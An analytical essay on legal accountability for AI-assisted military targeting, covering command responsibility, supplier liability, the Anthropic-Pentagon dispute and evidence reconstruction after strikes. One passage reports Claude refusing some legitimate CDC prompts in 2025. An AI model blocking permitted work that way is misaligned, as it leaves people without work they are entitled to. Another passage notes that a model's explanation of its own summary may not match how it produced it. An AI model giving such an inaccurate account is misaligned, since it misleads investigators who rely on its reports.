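Article 22 of the Rome Statute, which bans extending crimes by analogy, is another obstacle. Defenders of the proposal could reply that the ban applies to the definitions of crimes, not to Article 28's rules on who is responsible for them. But a defendant faces the same prison sentence either way, and few officers could have guessed that "forces" and "subordinates" included software. States could give officers fair warning by amending the Statute, but Spadaro doubts that an amendment would be useful, because whoever was nominally in control would always be liable, even without personal fault.

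The two sides mostly agree on what a good commander should do. Spadaro's reasonable measures include training operators in how a system works and fails, limiting where and when they may use it, collecting reports on its attacks and suspending its use after an error. Scharf and Bazzy want much the same supervision. The two sides differ over whether a commander who neglects this supervision becomes a war criminal when no subordinate has committed a crime. Under current law, Spadaro has the better argument.

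### Discipline after Kunduz and Kabul

A commander can be disciplined without having committed a war crime. In the American and British armed forces, for example, performing a duty negligently can be an offence, and superiors can reprimand an officer or remove one from command without a trial. A commander can therefore face discipline for setting an impossible pace or never asking how old the data was.

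The American response to the 2015 attack on the hospital in Kunduz shows how this can work. The military had already put the hospital on a list of places not to strike, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL, but the gunship's crew did not know they were firing on it. The aircraft's satellite radio had failed. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) contacted American forces within ten minutes of the start of the attack, but nobody passed the message to the crew, and the attack continued for nearly 30 minutes. Both the list and the call contained information that the military had but the crew did not.

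General Joseph Votel, then head of Central Command, said that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. He denied that this was a war crime, a label he said was "typically reserved for intentional acts", as CBS News reported. MSF's president disputed this, and her objection has some legal basis, because the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia treated recklessness as enough to make an attack on civilians a war crime. But a prosecutor would have had to find someone who recognised the risk of hitting a hospital and accepted it.

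The 16 people disciplined included a general, who lost his command, according to Stars and Stripes' *16 military personnel punished for deadly hospital airstrike in Afghanistan* (2016). He and four others had to leave Afghanistan, and three aircrew members had to go before boards deciding whether they could fly again. These punishments were mild for 42 deaths, but people above the aircrew were also punished.

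Nobody was punished for the 2021 drone strike in Kabul. Seven of the ten dead were children, and another victim, Zemerai Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, found errors that included a failure to notice a child just before the strike, according to JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021). He also found breakdowns in communication and in how the team identified and confirmed the target.

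JURIST reports that Said ruled out *criminal* negligence by the people involved, while the NZ Herald reports that he ruled out misconduct and negligence altogether. The difference matters because ordinary negligence would have been enough for discipline. The generals who led Central Command and Special Operations Command then recommended no punishments, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted their recommendations. Euronews' *No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians* (2021) reports that Austin approved improvements to strike procedures and that the United States was working to pay the victims' relatives.

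Neither attack is known to have followed an AI recommendation. Investigators found that particular people had broken particular rules at Kunduz, but they attributed the Kabul strike to failures in a process. The generals who recommended what to do after Kabul had reason to prefer that explanation, because one of them led the command responsible for the strike. When an AI system removes a lawful choice before the operator acts, that is also usually a failure in a process, so it may not lead to discipline even though the legal standard is low.

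A stricter professional standard already exists at sea. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, gives the example of a US Navy captain who is asleep in her cabin when her crew negligently causes a collision. The navy relieves her of command because she was responsible for building a crew that could act safely without her. Filler argues that commanders may likewise delegate a task to an AI system but remain responsible for the result. By this standard, the commander of a unit that approved targets without checking them could lose the post even if no officer had broken a rule.

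Removing officers in this way does not require proof of what they knew. It is fairer than convicting them of a crime on the same evidence, because they lose a position of trust rather than their liberty. The main danger is that officers who expect to lose their commands over any error will have a reason to hide errors. Armed forces could reduce that danger by treating concealment more severely than an error the commander reports.

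### When the recommendation comes from an ally's tool

A 2026 article on the Australian Army's website The Cove raises a problem for coalition forces. It describes an Australian commander who receives a recommendation from a model supplied by an ally. An allied intelligence cell that the commander has never met spent 16 hours studying the target's movements. The screen shows a confidence of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The commander asks whether the ally's standard or Australia's applies.

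The allies describe the human's role in different words. American policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", British policy for "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Australia has not published its own operational standard for AI recommendations, so according to the article, its commanders in practice follow whichever standard the ally built into the tool.

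The commander answers to Australian law. Australia, unlike the United States, has joined both Additional Protocol I and the Rome Statute. An American tool might classify a building as a military objective under the Pentagon's manual when the Protocol's stricter rule for doubtful cases would still protect it. An Australian commander who relied on that classification could put Australia in breach of the Protocol without realising that two rules were involved.

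Coalitions also weaken command responsibility. The Australian commander has no effective control over the allied analysts and cannot punish them. If one of them knowingly passed on false intelligence, Article 28 would not make the commander responsible for it. An allied general may also have no power to discipline the Australian operator. Australia's criminal code narrows the doctrine further, because it replaces "should have known" with recklessness. A commander who never considered that subordinates might be committing crimes could escape liability in an Australian court but not necessarily at the ICC.

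The Cove proposes that units write their own procedures until official doctrine is updated. Under one procedure, the legal officer asks whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful. Under another, the operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's identity and the source of its data, and the commander acknowledges each item before authorising the strike. A commander who had acknowledged that nobody had verified the training data would find it hard to claim later that they hadn't known.

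## Can designers, buyers and suppliers be held responsible?

The operator and the commander in Nardacci's scenario received a drone that could not report a surrender. If the choice to spare the man was gone before they received it, it seems natural to attribute the decisive act to the people who designed or bought the drone. Scharf and Bazzy take this view of systems like Lavender, arguing that software which filters targets in advance moves discretion from commanders to the people who set its logic, thresholds and training data. They argue that those people in effect take part in the targeting.

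Those people do different jobs, however, and some work for the army. +972's sources said that officers, not programmers, changed Lavender's threshold. In the drone case, at least four people or teams could have changed the outcome.

| Who | What they decided | What would count against them |
|---|---|---|
| The official who wrote the requirement | To ask for software that finds "hostile actors", without mentioning surrender | Knowing that the drone would fly where fighters often give up |
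| The engineer or officer who set the threshold | How much evidence makes someone a "threat" | Choosing a figure that yields more targets without measuring the errors |
| The official who accepted the system | To sign for it after testing | Noticing that no test included a surrender |
| The team that maintains it in the field | Which faults to fix first | Receiving reports of strikes on men with raised hands and doing nothing |

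Everyone who designed, bought or supplied the drone may have done their job as written. The engineers built it to meet the requirement, the testers checked it against the same requirement, and it passed. The official who wrote the requirement had the most power over the design but knew the least about any particular strike. The maintenance team may have little power over the design, but it receives the reports of what went wrong, so it may have the knowledge required for a criminal charge.

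### Can an engineer be an accessory to a war crime?

Under Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute, a person who aids a crime, including by supplying the means, can be guilty as an accessory, but only if they act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. In a 2016 case about bribed witnesses, ICC trial judges held that knowing one's help will assist the offender is not enough.

Earlier international tribunals required less. At the tribunals for the former Yugoslavia, Rwanda and Sierra Leone, an accessory had to contribute substantially to the crime and know that the contribution would assist it. Partly on this basis, appeals judges in 2013 upheld a 50-year sentence for Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia, who had armed rebels in Sierra Leone while knowing about their atrocities.

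The difference between requiring knowledge and requiring purpose matters to suppliers, who usually sell to make money. Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, sold Saddam Hussein's government a chemical for making mustard gas. A Dutch court convicted him of complicity in war crimes in 2005 because he knew what Iraq would use the chemical for, although his motive was money. He would have had a much better defence under the ICC's purpose standard.

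But under either standard there must be a crime to aid, and an operator's honest mistake is usually not one. The difference between purpose and knowledge matters when the system's users are themselves committing crimes. Suppose a unit uses a phone-tracking tool to hunt civilians, and the supplier's staff find out but keep the tool running. They could be accessories under the older knowledge standard, but probably not under Article 25(3)(c), which requires purpose. By contrast, if an engineer suppressed surrender warnings so that operators would kill men who had given up, a court could treat the engineer as committing the crime through the innocent operators.

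Scharf and Bazzy rely on another provision, Article 25(3)(d), which covers intentional contributions to a crime by a group with a common purpose. The contributor does not have to share the group's aim if they know the group intends to commit the crime. In 2014 the ICC used this provision to convict Germain Katanga, who had supplied weapons and support to a Congolese militia that attacked the village of Bogoro. Scharf and Bazzy would apply similar reasoning to programmers, procurement officers and commanders who continue with a system they know carries a substantial risk of unlawful harm. They would also include people who should have known they were enabling a system that bypassed legal safeguards.

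The comparison with Katanga is weak, because his militia meant to attack civilians and he knew it. A targeting cell that trusts Lavender normally means to attack militants, so there is no criminal intention for a programmer to know about. Article 25(3)(d) also does not cover people who should have known of a criminal intention but did not. The argument is stronger against people who serve an openly unlawful policy, such as engineers who keep a targeting system running after learning that commanders use it to kill civilian officials. But the ICC could try only the individuals, because it has no jurisdiction over companies.

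### Work done before the war

War crimes have to be connected to an armed conflict, but engineers may have finished a classifier years before the war. If a prosecutor charged one of them with committing a war crime, the defence could argue that writing software in peacetime does not take place in the context of an armed conflict. The prosecutor might reply that the conduct continued until the software was used in an attack, but no international court has settled this point for software.

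Timing is less of an obstacle to accessory liability, because the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted that help can come before the crime. Knowledge is a greater obstacle, since an engineer working in peacetime usually doesn't know which war the software will be used in, or that anyone will use it to commit a crime.

People who maintain the software during a war know about the war and may also see reports of errors. Some Palantir employees, for example, work inside Central Command's headquarters. Nothing public suggests that any of them knew about the wrong label at Minab, but in another case such staff could know far more than the original designers.

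### Does a weapon review cover decision support software?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a State that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The duty falls on the State, so an engineer does not breach it. The United States has not joined the Protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy.

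Blanchard and Bruun write that it is unclear how far Article 36 covers decision support systems, especially components such as critical software. The ICRC argues that Article 36 covers systems built into weapon platforms, as "means" of warfare, and systems that influence how forces use their weapons, as "methods". On this view, the drone's classifier needs a review, and Lavender probably does too, although the IDF calls it a database.

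One objection to the ICRC's view is that maps and spreadsheets also influence how forces use weapons, and nobody expects a legal review of each one. A workable limit would be to review only software that performs part of a task the law gives to attackers, such as sorting people into fighters and civilians. That would cover Lavender, however the army described it, but not a spreadsheet that tracks fuel.

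Updates make weapon reviews harder. The ICRC's 2006 guide to weapon reviews calls for a new review when a modification alters a weapon's function. But retraining a classifier on new data could change whom it selects without changing its official function, and lowering a threshold may not involve new software. Officers reportedly lowered Lavender's threshold on some days, and a lawyer who reviewed only new versions of the system would have missed those changes.

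A review also cannot check every fact that the software will later use. No one could have expected a reviewer of Maven to discover that one building in Minab had become a school. But the reviewer could have asked whether users would see the age of a target's record, and whether Maven would warn them if it was old. A reviewer of the drone might have approved flights against missile launchers in open desert but not against people in a crowded city. That restriction would help only if it reached the commander who planned the missions.

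### Why the Flight 655 families could not sue the makers of Aegis

Victims' families can sue a supplier without proving that anyone committed a crime, but American law gives military suppliers strong protection. The main defence comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court case. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, drowned after a crash off the Virginia coast. His family argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water.

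The court held that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if three conditions are met:

- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment conformed to them;
- the supplier warned the government of dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

The reasoning is that the government chose the design, and lawsuits against the supplier would indirectly penalise that choice. An appeals court later applied the defence to an Army helicopter that crashed in Afghanistan after its engines shut down in bad weather (Thomson Reuters, 2012).

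In the drone case, the supplier would have a good defence if the army had approved a list of the classifier's categories, unless the supplier had failed to disclose a danger it knew of. If the army had asked only for software "to find threats" and left the categories to the supplier, the specifications might not be precise enough for that defence. The supplier has to disclose only the dangers it already knows of, so the rule gives it little reason to look for faults.

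A second defence applies to combat, and the leading case concerns Iran Air Flight 655. The victims' heirs sued the United States over the crew's alleged negligence, and several companies over alleged design defects in Aegis, the computerised air defence system of the USS Vincennes. In *Koohi v. United States* (Reinhardt, 1992), the appeals court rejected both sets of claims. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which governs negligence suits against the government, excludes combat claims only "during time of war", but the judges held that this included the undeclared conflict with Iran in the Persian Gulf.

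The companies did not share the government's immunity. But the judges held that American forces owe no duty of reasonable care to the people they direct force against in an authorised operation. Making the manufacturers liable would have created such a duty indirectly. In a footnote, Reinhardt added that there would also have been no basis for a negligence claim against the manufacturers if the crew had known the aircraft was civilian. On this reasoning, the makers of Aegis were not liable whether or not the crew had made a mistake.

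Reinhardt gave three reasons for the combat exception. Congress did not want troops to worry about lawsuits during battle, it made little sense to compensate only a few of a war's many innocent victims, and few Americans would want to punish servicemen for defending their lives. The first and third reasons apply less well to manufacturers. Engineers have months to test a display, and more caution at that stage need not slow anyone down in battle. The best argument for protecting manufacturers is that a company afraid of lawsuits might design its systems so cautiously that they endangered the troops using them.

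Because the case ended before trial, no court examined whether the design of Aegis contributed to the mistake. The Navy's inquiry found that the system had recorded the airliner climbing, while crew members reported it descending. A trial could have examined how clearly the screens showed the change in altitude.

The scope of the ruling is uncertain. Reinhardt also noted that the airliner had taken off from a joint civilian and military airport, was flying near a combat zone and had not communicated its civilian status. The Minab families could argue that a school is different. The Congressional Research Service's *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors* reported that courts disagree significantly about how broadly the combat exception protects contractors. Families would also have to work out which company to sue. The defendants in an earlier suit over Flight 655, which Tashima described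 in *Nejad v. United States*, included 12 defence contractors.

### Should suppliers pay without proof of fault?

Under strict liability, a supplier would be responsible even if it had taken all reasonable care. Scharf and Bazzy discuss a criminal version proposed by Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake, in which taking part in an AI-assisted military system could be enough for guilt. The proposal draws on joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine that the Yugoslavia tribunal used to convict members of a group for one another's crimes. Scharf and Bazzy object that even the broadest form of the doctrine requires the crime to be foreseeable. The ICC has not applied that form, and the tribunal for Cambodia found that it had no basis in customary law in 1975. Scharf and Bazzy also warn that negotiating a new treaty could give States a chance to weaken the existing law of war.

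Strict liability is easier to defend when the penalty is money. Families would not need to prove negligence from secret code and classified records, and suppliers would have a reason to look for faults. Suppose a warning about old records costs $5 million to build and would prevent ten wrongful deaths. A supplier liable for $1 million per death would save $5 million overall by building it, but if courts blocked every claim, building it would save the supplier nothing.

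However, the supplier does not choose the targets, update the army's databases or decide how quickly staff must work. It would have to pay even when a commander ignored its warnings. It would probably pass the expected cost on to the government through higher prices, and American agencies can agree to cover contractors' losses from unusually hazardous work. Taxpayers would then pay, and the supplier would have less reason to improve its product. Families would still have to prove causation, which at Minab would mean showing that Maven contributed to the strike and did not merely pass on the database's mistake.

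The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed making States pay for the civilian harm they cause in war, whether or not they broke the law. This seems better than making suppliers strictly liable to victims, because the State decides whether to buy the system and how to use it. The State could still recover money from a supplier that delivered a defective product. The difficulty is getting States to agree to pay.

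### When the contract and the users disagree

A contract can make the government responsible for the data while users assume that the software checks it. Palantir gave a similar account of its responsibilities after Minab. Such a clause is reasonable because a software company cannot visit every building in a military database. But it mainly settles which party is liable for bad data. An analyst has probably never read the contract and may not know whether the software will warn about an old record. The clause also doesn't reduce the State's duty to verify targets.

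The clause might not protect a supplier that knew its users had misunderstood the product. Suppose its engineers heard targeting staff say, wrongly, that the software caught old records, and did not correct the staff. The victims' lawyers could argue that the company had not disclosed a known danger, and *Boyle* requires that disclosure. The company would reply that the government had signed the contract and therefore knew what the software did not do. There is no public evidence that this happened with Maven.

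The official who accepts the system is well placed to prevent the misunderstanding, because they can compare the contract with the users' training. If the contract makes the government responsible for checking for old data and the training doesn't mention this, the official should find out, before signing, who will do the checking.

### Anthropic, the Pentagon and the power to set limits

Suppliers can also restrict a system deliberately. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is about whether a company should be able to do this when the military considers the restricted uses lawful.

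American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, which allowed it to exclude Claude from defence work.

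The Pentagon holds that the government decides how to fight and that a supplier should not have a veto. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the military faces operational uncertainty if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Voters can remove a government but not a company's managers. A commander also needs to know before an operation whether the software will do what the plan requires.

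Anthropic replied that it was describing the limits of its own product. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. The company said it had never objected to particular military operations, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A manufacturer may well know more than its customer about how a product fails, but this supports Anthropic's position more strongly on autonomous weapons than on surveillance, where the company was also judging what the law ought to allow.

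Two courts have reached different results under different statutes. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the company did not fit a statute about sabotage by an adversary. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the second statute also covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks met this description, even without a bad motive. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the phrase covered only subversive or deceptive conduct. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor whose lawful restrictions it disliked.

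The appeals ruling remains in force for now. Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider it on 13 October (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, but the court had not announced a decision by early December.

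The two rulings also concern different kinds of limit. The California court found that the military usage policy was purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce it technically and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. A contractual limit forbids a use but does not remove the option from the operator's screen. The Washington court considered restrictions trained into the model, which can make it refuse a task.

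A built-in restriction can also block work that nobody meant to stop. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. In a targeting cell, a similar refusal might stop an unlawful strike, but it might also stop an analyst from examining an image for signs of surrender.

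Neither side's preferred contract would have saved the man in Nardacci's scenario. Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare would not apply because a human approved the strike, and a clause permitting "all lawful uses" doesn't specify what the operator must be able to see.

### Decision sovereignty

In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) use the dispute to argue that States should keep control of the decisions their AI systems support, even when companies supply the models. They divide this "decision sovereignty" into control over six things: which outputs may inform which actions, how tasks pass between models and reviewers, when the model changes, what it refuses to do, what the logs record, and who gives final approval.

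A supplier can influence these decisions without giving orders or having bad intentions. It can build in refusals, change the model through an update, threaten to withdraw it, or withhold the information needed to explain the model's behaviour. Users may also gradually adapt their expectations to what the model does well.

Wei and Shu's remedy is to treat each model as a replaceable part. The State would own the surrounding software, which would send tasks to the models, apply the rules, call for human review and keep the records. If a supplier withdrew its model or changed it unacceptably, the State could switch to another. The proposal is conceptual, no experiment supports it, and it promotes a framework whose inner workings Wei and Shu keep secret.

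The design would make some questions of responsibility easier to answer. If State officials controlled the rules and the final display, they could not blame a supplier's hidden settings for a missing warning, and the logs would record which version of the model had produced the label. But State ownership does not ensure that the operator can spare someone. Lavender was reportedly the Israeli army's own system, and its users still had little chance to check a name. An army that owned all the software around the drone's classifier could omit surrender from it as easily as a company could.

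Replacing models also creates a risk that Wei and Shu do not address. They want every model's output converted into a common format, so that the rest of the system does not depend on one supplier. That format might have fields only for a label, a location and a confidence score. If a new model can also output "hands raised, possible surrender", the conversion will drop that warning unless someone adds a field for it. The official who approved the format would then have removed the operator's choice, even though the supplier's model had detected the surrender.

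## How can investigators establish what the operator knew?

The operator of Nardacci's drone could be a war criminal, a careless soldier or a blameless one, depending on what a screen showed for a few seconds and how the operator understood it. Investigators have to reconstruct both from recordings, logs and testimony, sometimes years later. The armed force under investigation usually holds most of the records.

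### The Rendulic rule

The law judges attackers on the information available at the time of the attack. Lawyers call this the Rendulic rule, after Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose troops burned homes across northern Norway and forced out the inhabitants in late 1944. He said he had feared a Soviet advance, which never came. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted him on other charges but acquitted him on this one, because it considered the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time". *The Rendulic Rule and the Law of Aerial Warfare* (Piątkowski, 2013) explains that the rule covers commanders who trusted intelligence that later proved outdated or false.

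The Lieber Institute's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (2023), which summarises a book on the Rendulic case, concludes that the rule protects a mistake only if it is reasonable as well as honest, and that attackers who fail to check their information act unreasonably. This is stricter than Coco's reading of the Rome Statute, under which a mistake only has to be honest. Investigators in a criminal case therefore need to know what the operator believed and, if the stricter view is right, what the operator could have checked.

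It is less clear to whom the information must be "available". When the United Kingdom ratified Additional Protocol I, it declared that commanders must base their decisions on the information "reasonably available to them at the relevant time". As with feasible precautions, this should depend on whose conduct is in question, because video stored on a server may be available to an army but not to an operator who cannot open it in time.

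Rendulic's trial shows what can go wrong when nobody carefully reconstructs the information a defendant had. The judges did not establish what he knew about each place and date, and the prosecutors left inconsistencies in the testimony unchallenged. According to the Lieber Institute, historians who studied documents from the time found that he thought some destruction was necessary, but not the devastation of the whole region. The Nazi official who governed Norway proposed that plan, and Hitler approved it. Rendulic probably adopted military necessity as a justification afterwards.

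### Four layers of knowledge

The phrase "what the operator knew" can refer to four different things:

- what the system held, such as stored video of the raised hands;
- what the screen showed;
- what the operator attended to;
- what the operator believed.

The system may hold information that the operator misunderstands or never sees. For example, it may have video of a man surrendering while the screen shows only a map. Even if the screen shows the video, the operator may be reading the label instead, or may see the man's raised hands and think he is shielding his eyes from the sun. An operator can also believe something that the screen never showed, because a colleague said it over the radio.

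Investigators may need to establish four things: what data the system held, what the screen showed, what the operator paid attention to, and what the operator believed. The first two help to establish whether the operator had a choice. The third bears on whether the operator was careless, and the fourth on criminal intent. The evidence usually becomes weaker in that order, because computers can record what they stored and displayed, but investigators have to infer what a person believed.

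Sami Said, the inspector general who reviewed the 2021 drone strike in Kabul, found that a child was visible in the footage two minutes before the launch, but he said that viewers would notice the child only if they were looking for one. The footage therefore does not prove that anyone in the strike team noticed the child.

### Investigating the drone strike

Suppose investigators open an inquiry into Nardacci's drone strike the next morning. Their first job is to copy the records before anyone overwrites them.

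| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Original sensor video | Whether and when the man raised his hands | Whether the video reached the operator |
| Model version and saved output | Which label the software produced | How the operator understood the label |
| Category list and thresholds | Whether the software could have reported a surrender | Why it had no such category |
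| Recording of the screen | What the operator could see | Where the operator looked |
| Interface log | Which options the operator had, what they opened and how long they took | What they were thinking |
| Radio and text messages | What others told the operator, and any doubts they voiced | Doubts they kept to themselves |
| Training records and unit orders | What the operator should have known about the software, and how much time they had | Whether they remembered the training |

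In this invented version, the approval request appears at 14:06:52 and the operator approves it 12 seconds later, at 14:07:04. At first the investigators have only the sensor video and the record of the approval. The man's hands were up for the whole 12 seconds, so it looks as if the operator knowingly killed someone who had surrendered.

The screen recording shows a map, an icon and the words "still present in threat zone", but no video, so investigators turn to the people who designed the display. The interface log then reveals a button that would have opened the video in two seconds. Other operators in the unit often used it, so this operator now seems careless. But investigators then find a unit order telling operators to decide within 15 seconds and not to open video for anyone the software has labelled a threat. The commander who issued the order has to explain why.

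Finally, investigators find that the operator texted a colleague eight seconds before approving the strike, asking, "Has he given up?" The operator had therefore considered that the man might have surrendered, which could support a charge of recklessness where the law allows one. If the colleague replied "No, he's still armed", the exchange would help the defence instead. Investigators would blame different people for the same strike, or reach different views of the operator's guilt, depending on which of these records they stopped at.

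Small timing errors can matter as much as missing records. In another version, the video was open, but the man did not raise his hands until 14:07:01 by the drone's clock. The picture took two seconds to reach the operator, so the hands appeared on the screen at 14:07:03, one second before the approval. If the drone's clock was two seconds slow, they appeared at 14:07:05, one second after the approval.

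What the operator knew after the approval may also matter. If the missile hit at 14:07:29 and the operator could have steered it away, they had up to 24 seconds to see the hands and act. They would still have had a duty to cancel an unlawful attack during that time, and an inquiry that examined only the 12 seconds before the approval would miss this later opportunity to stop it.

Design records can help establish why the software had no surrender category. Nardacci suggests looking for requirements that exclude signs of surrender, test plans without a surrender scenario, supplier documents describing the feature as unsupported, and designs that give operators no way to refer a doubtful case. A missing test may only mean that nobody thought of it, whereas an email rejecting a surrender category because it would cause too many false alarms shows that someone made a choice. Neither shows what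 the operator knew unless the training course included that information.

### The records that helped to clear a German colonel

A German case shows how much recordings can matter. In September 2009 Colonel Georg Klein ordered American aircraft to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen near Kunduz, Afghanistan. The bombs killed dozens of people, many of them civilians. Klein said he had believed only insurgents were at the site. German prosecutors closed the case in 2010 because they accepted his account.

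In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights held that Germany had investigated the deaths adequately. Besides Klein's own account, the prosecutors had recordings of the radio traffic with the pilots and infrared images from the aircraft. An informant had repeatedly told Klein's staff that no civilians were present. The people in the images looked like dots, so Klein could not have identified them that way.

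Those records were good evidence of what Klein had been told and shown. More recordings would not have settled whether he should have relied on one informant. He had also turned down the pilots' suggestion of a low pass to scatter the crowd before the attack. With a decision support system, the software's output takes the place of the informant, so investigators need an equally reliable record of what the system showed the operator.

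### Why investigators may be unable to replay the decision

Running the same data through the software again may not reproduce what the operator saw. If the supplier has updated the classifier since the strike, a new test shows only what the updated version does. Investigators need the original version, its settings, the original input and any data the software retrieved from other databases. If the system is an agent that learns from earlier cases, they would also need to restore its memory as it was at the minute of the strike.

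Even the right version may label a compressed copy of the drone's video differently from the original. Joseph Chapa, a former military officer who studies military ethics, told a congressional commission in September 2026 that small changes in input can substantially change the output of statistical AI systems, Military Times reported.

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so running the model again may not reproduce the operator's summary. If investigators gave a model the same evidence 100 times and 30 of its summaries mentioned raised hands, they would know that the model could have mentioned the hands, but not whether the operator's summary did. Asking the model to explain the original summary doesn't help much, because the explanation may not match how the model produced it. The best evidence is a saved copy of the text the operator read.

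Just Security's *Investigating (Mis)conduct in War is Already Difficult* considers whether AI will make evidence harder to collect. Investigators may be unable to tell how a machine-learning system reached a recommendation, but digital systems can also keep detailed logs of the moments before an attack. To establish what the operator knew, investigators need a recording of the screen more than an account of the system's hidden workings, because the operator could not see those workings either. The hidden workings matter more when investigators ask the designers why the software got the label wrong.

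Interface logs don't reliably show what an operator paid attention to. A log can show that a video window was open for 12 seconds, but the operator may have spent those seconds reading a message. Eye-tracking equipment would show where the operator looked, though people can look directly at something without noticing it. In a 2013 experiment, the psychologists Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe inserted a picture of a gorilla into lung scans and asked 24 radiologists to search them for signs of cancer. Twenty missed the gorilla, and most of those had looked directly at it.

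The operator's own account has weaknesses too. By the time of the interview, the operator usually knows that the man had surrendered, which can change what they remember. They may recall a doubt they never had, or become certain that nothing looked wrong. In Mosier, Skitka and Heers's simulator study, pilots remembered cues that had never appeared. Interviewing the operator before they see the footage again would reduce this risk, but they could still lie.

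Investigators may be unable to obtain some records. A supplier may hold the old model and treat its thresholds as trade secrets, and an ally may refuse to release the intelligence behind a label. The Rome Statute lets States resist disclosing information that would harm their national security, and the ICC has no police force to search a defence ministry. The Pentagon has still not published its inquiry into the Minab strike. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch told the congressional commission that information about military AI often comes from journalists and whistleblowers, not governments.

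If records are missing, the consequences should depend on who controlled them. In a criminal trial, doubt about what the operator saw must benefit the operator, who probably did not control the records. A State that failed to keep or release them has a much weaker claim to the benefit of the doubt. In the 1949 Corfu Channel case, about British warships that struck mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice allowed a State to rely more freely on inference when its opponent had exclusive control of the place where the evidence lay. A court could apply the same reasoning when a State has exclusive control of the server that holds the records.

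### Would the operator have acted differently?

The operator might have approved the strike even if the screen had shown "possible surrender", so proving that the warning was missing does not prove that it would have saved the man. This matters most when investigators examine the responsibility of the designers and the State, because the missing category caused his death only if a warning would probably have changed the decision.

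A State can breach its duty to take precautions even if they would have failed, but the victims may then receive no compensation. In 2007 the International Court of Justice found that Serbia had breached its duty to try to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica. It refused to award financial compensation because nobody had shown with enough certainty that Serbia could have stopped the killings.

The operator's past decisions are one source of evidence. An operator who regularly refused strikes after earlier warnings would probably have heeded this one, while an operator who had approved all of the last 300 requests, including those with warnings, might not have. But the approvals are ambiguous evidence, because an operator who had only a few seconds for each request might have behaved differently with more time.

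Investigators could also run an experiment. Suppose 38 of 40 trained operators approve the strike when shown the original screen, but only 8 of another 40 approve it when the same screen includes a surrender warning. If the groups are comparable and the warning never makes anyone more willing to fire, it would have stopped about 30 of the 38 who approved without it. That suggests a 79% chance (30 ÷ 38) that the warning would have stopped an operator who approved the original strike.

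A figure of 79% could meet the civil standard of more likely than not, but it falls well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. The participants would know that nobody was going to die, and they might guess why investigators were testing them. Investigators also shouldn't assume that a warning would have worked, because accurate labels made no measurable difference in the experiment by Dobos and colleagues.

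### What States have to investigate

States have a duty to investigate suspected war crimes. The Geneva Conventions require them to search for people alleged to have committed grave breaches and bring them before a court, and to suppress other violations. But according to Just Security, the law of war does not specify how States must investigate or which evidence they must collect. An army could therefore investigate every suspicious strike without having kept a record of what the operator saw on screen.

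In 2019 the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, a Swiss law-of-war research centre, published non-binding guidelines for States on how to investigate. The guidelines say investigations should be independent, impartial, thorough and prompt, and advise armed forces to record their operations before anything goes wrong. They also distinguish criminal investigations, which ask whether a particular person is guilty, from administrative ones, which can look for failures in procedures and equipment.

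The type of investigation affects what investigators are likely to find. Just Security reports that critics have accused States of being too quick to label incidents as accidents instead of looking for systemic causes. If the drone operator made an honest mistake, a criminal investigation of that operator may correctly end without charges and never establish why the software ignored raised hands. An administrative inquiry could start with that question, but it would need access to the design records as well as the operator.

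### The Pentagon's unfinished database

The Pentagon stopped funding a system that would have made patterns of civilian harm easier to find. Its 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm contained 133 actions to be completed by the end of September 2025. The plan was meant to produce, among other things, a platform where all commands would report incidents in a standard form and store the data. An evaluation by the DoD Inspector General (2026), published in May, found that the Army had completed three of five preliminary versions before it ended the funding. The platform was due to enter use on 1 October 2025 but never did.

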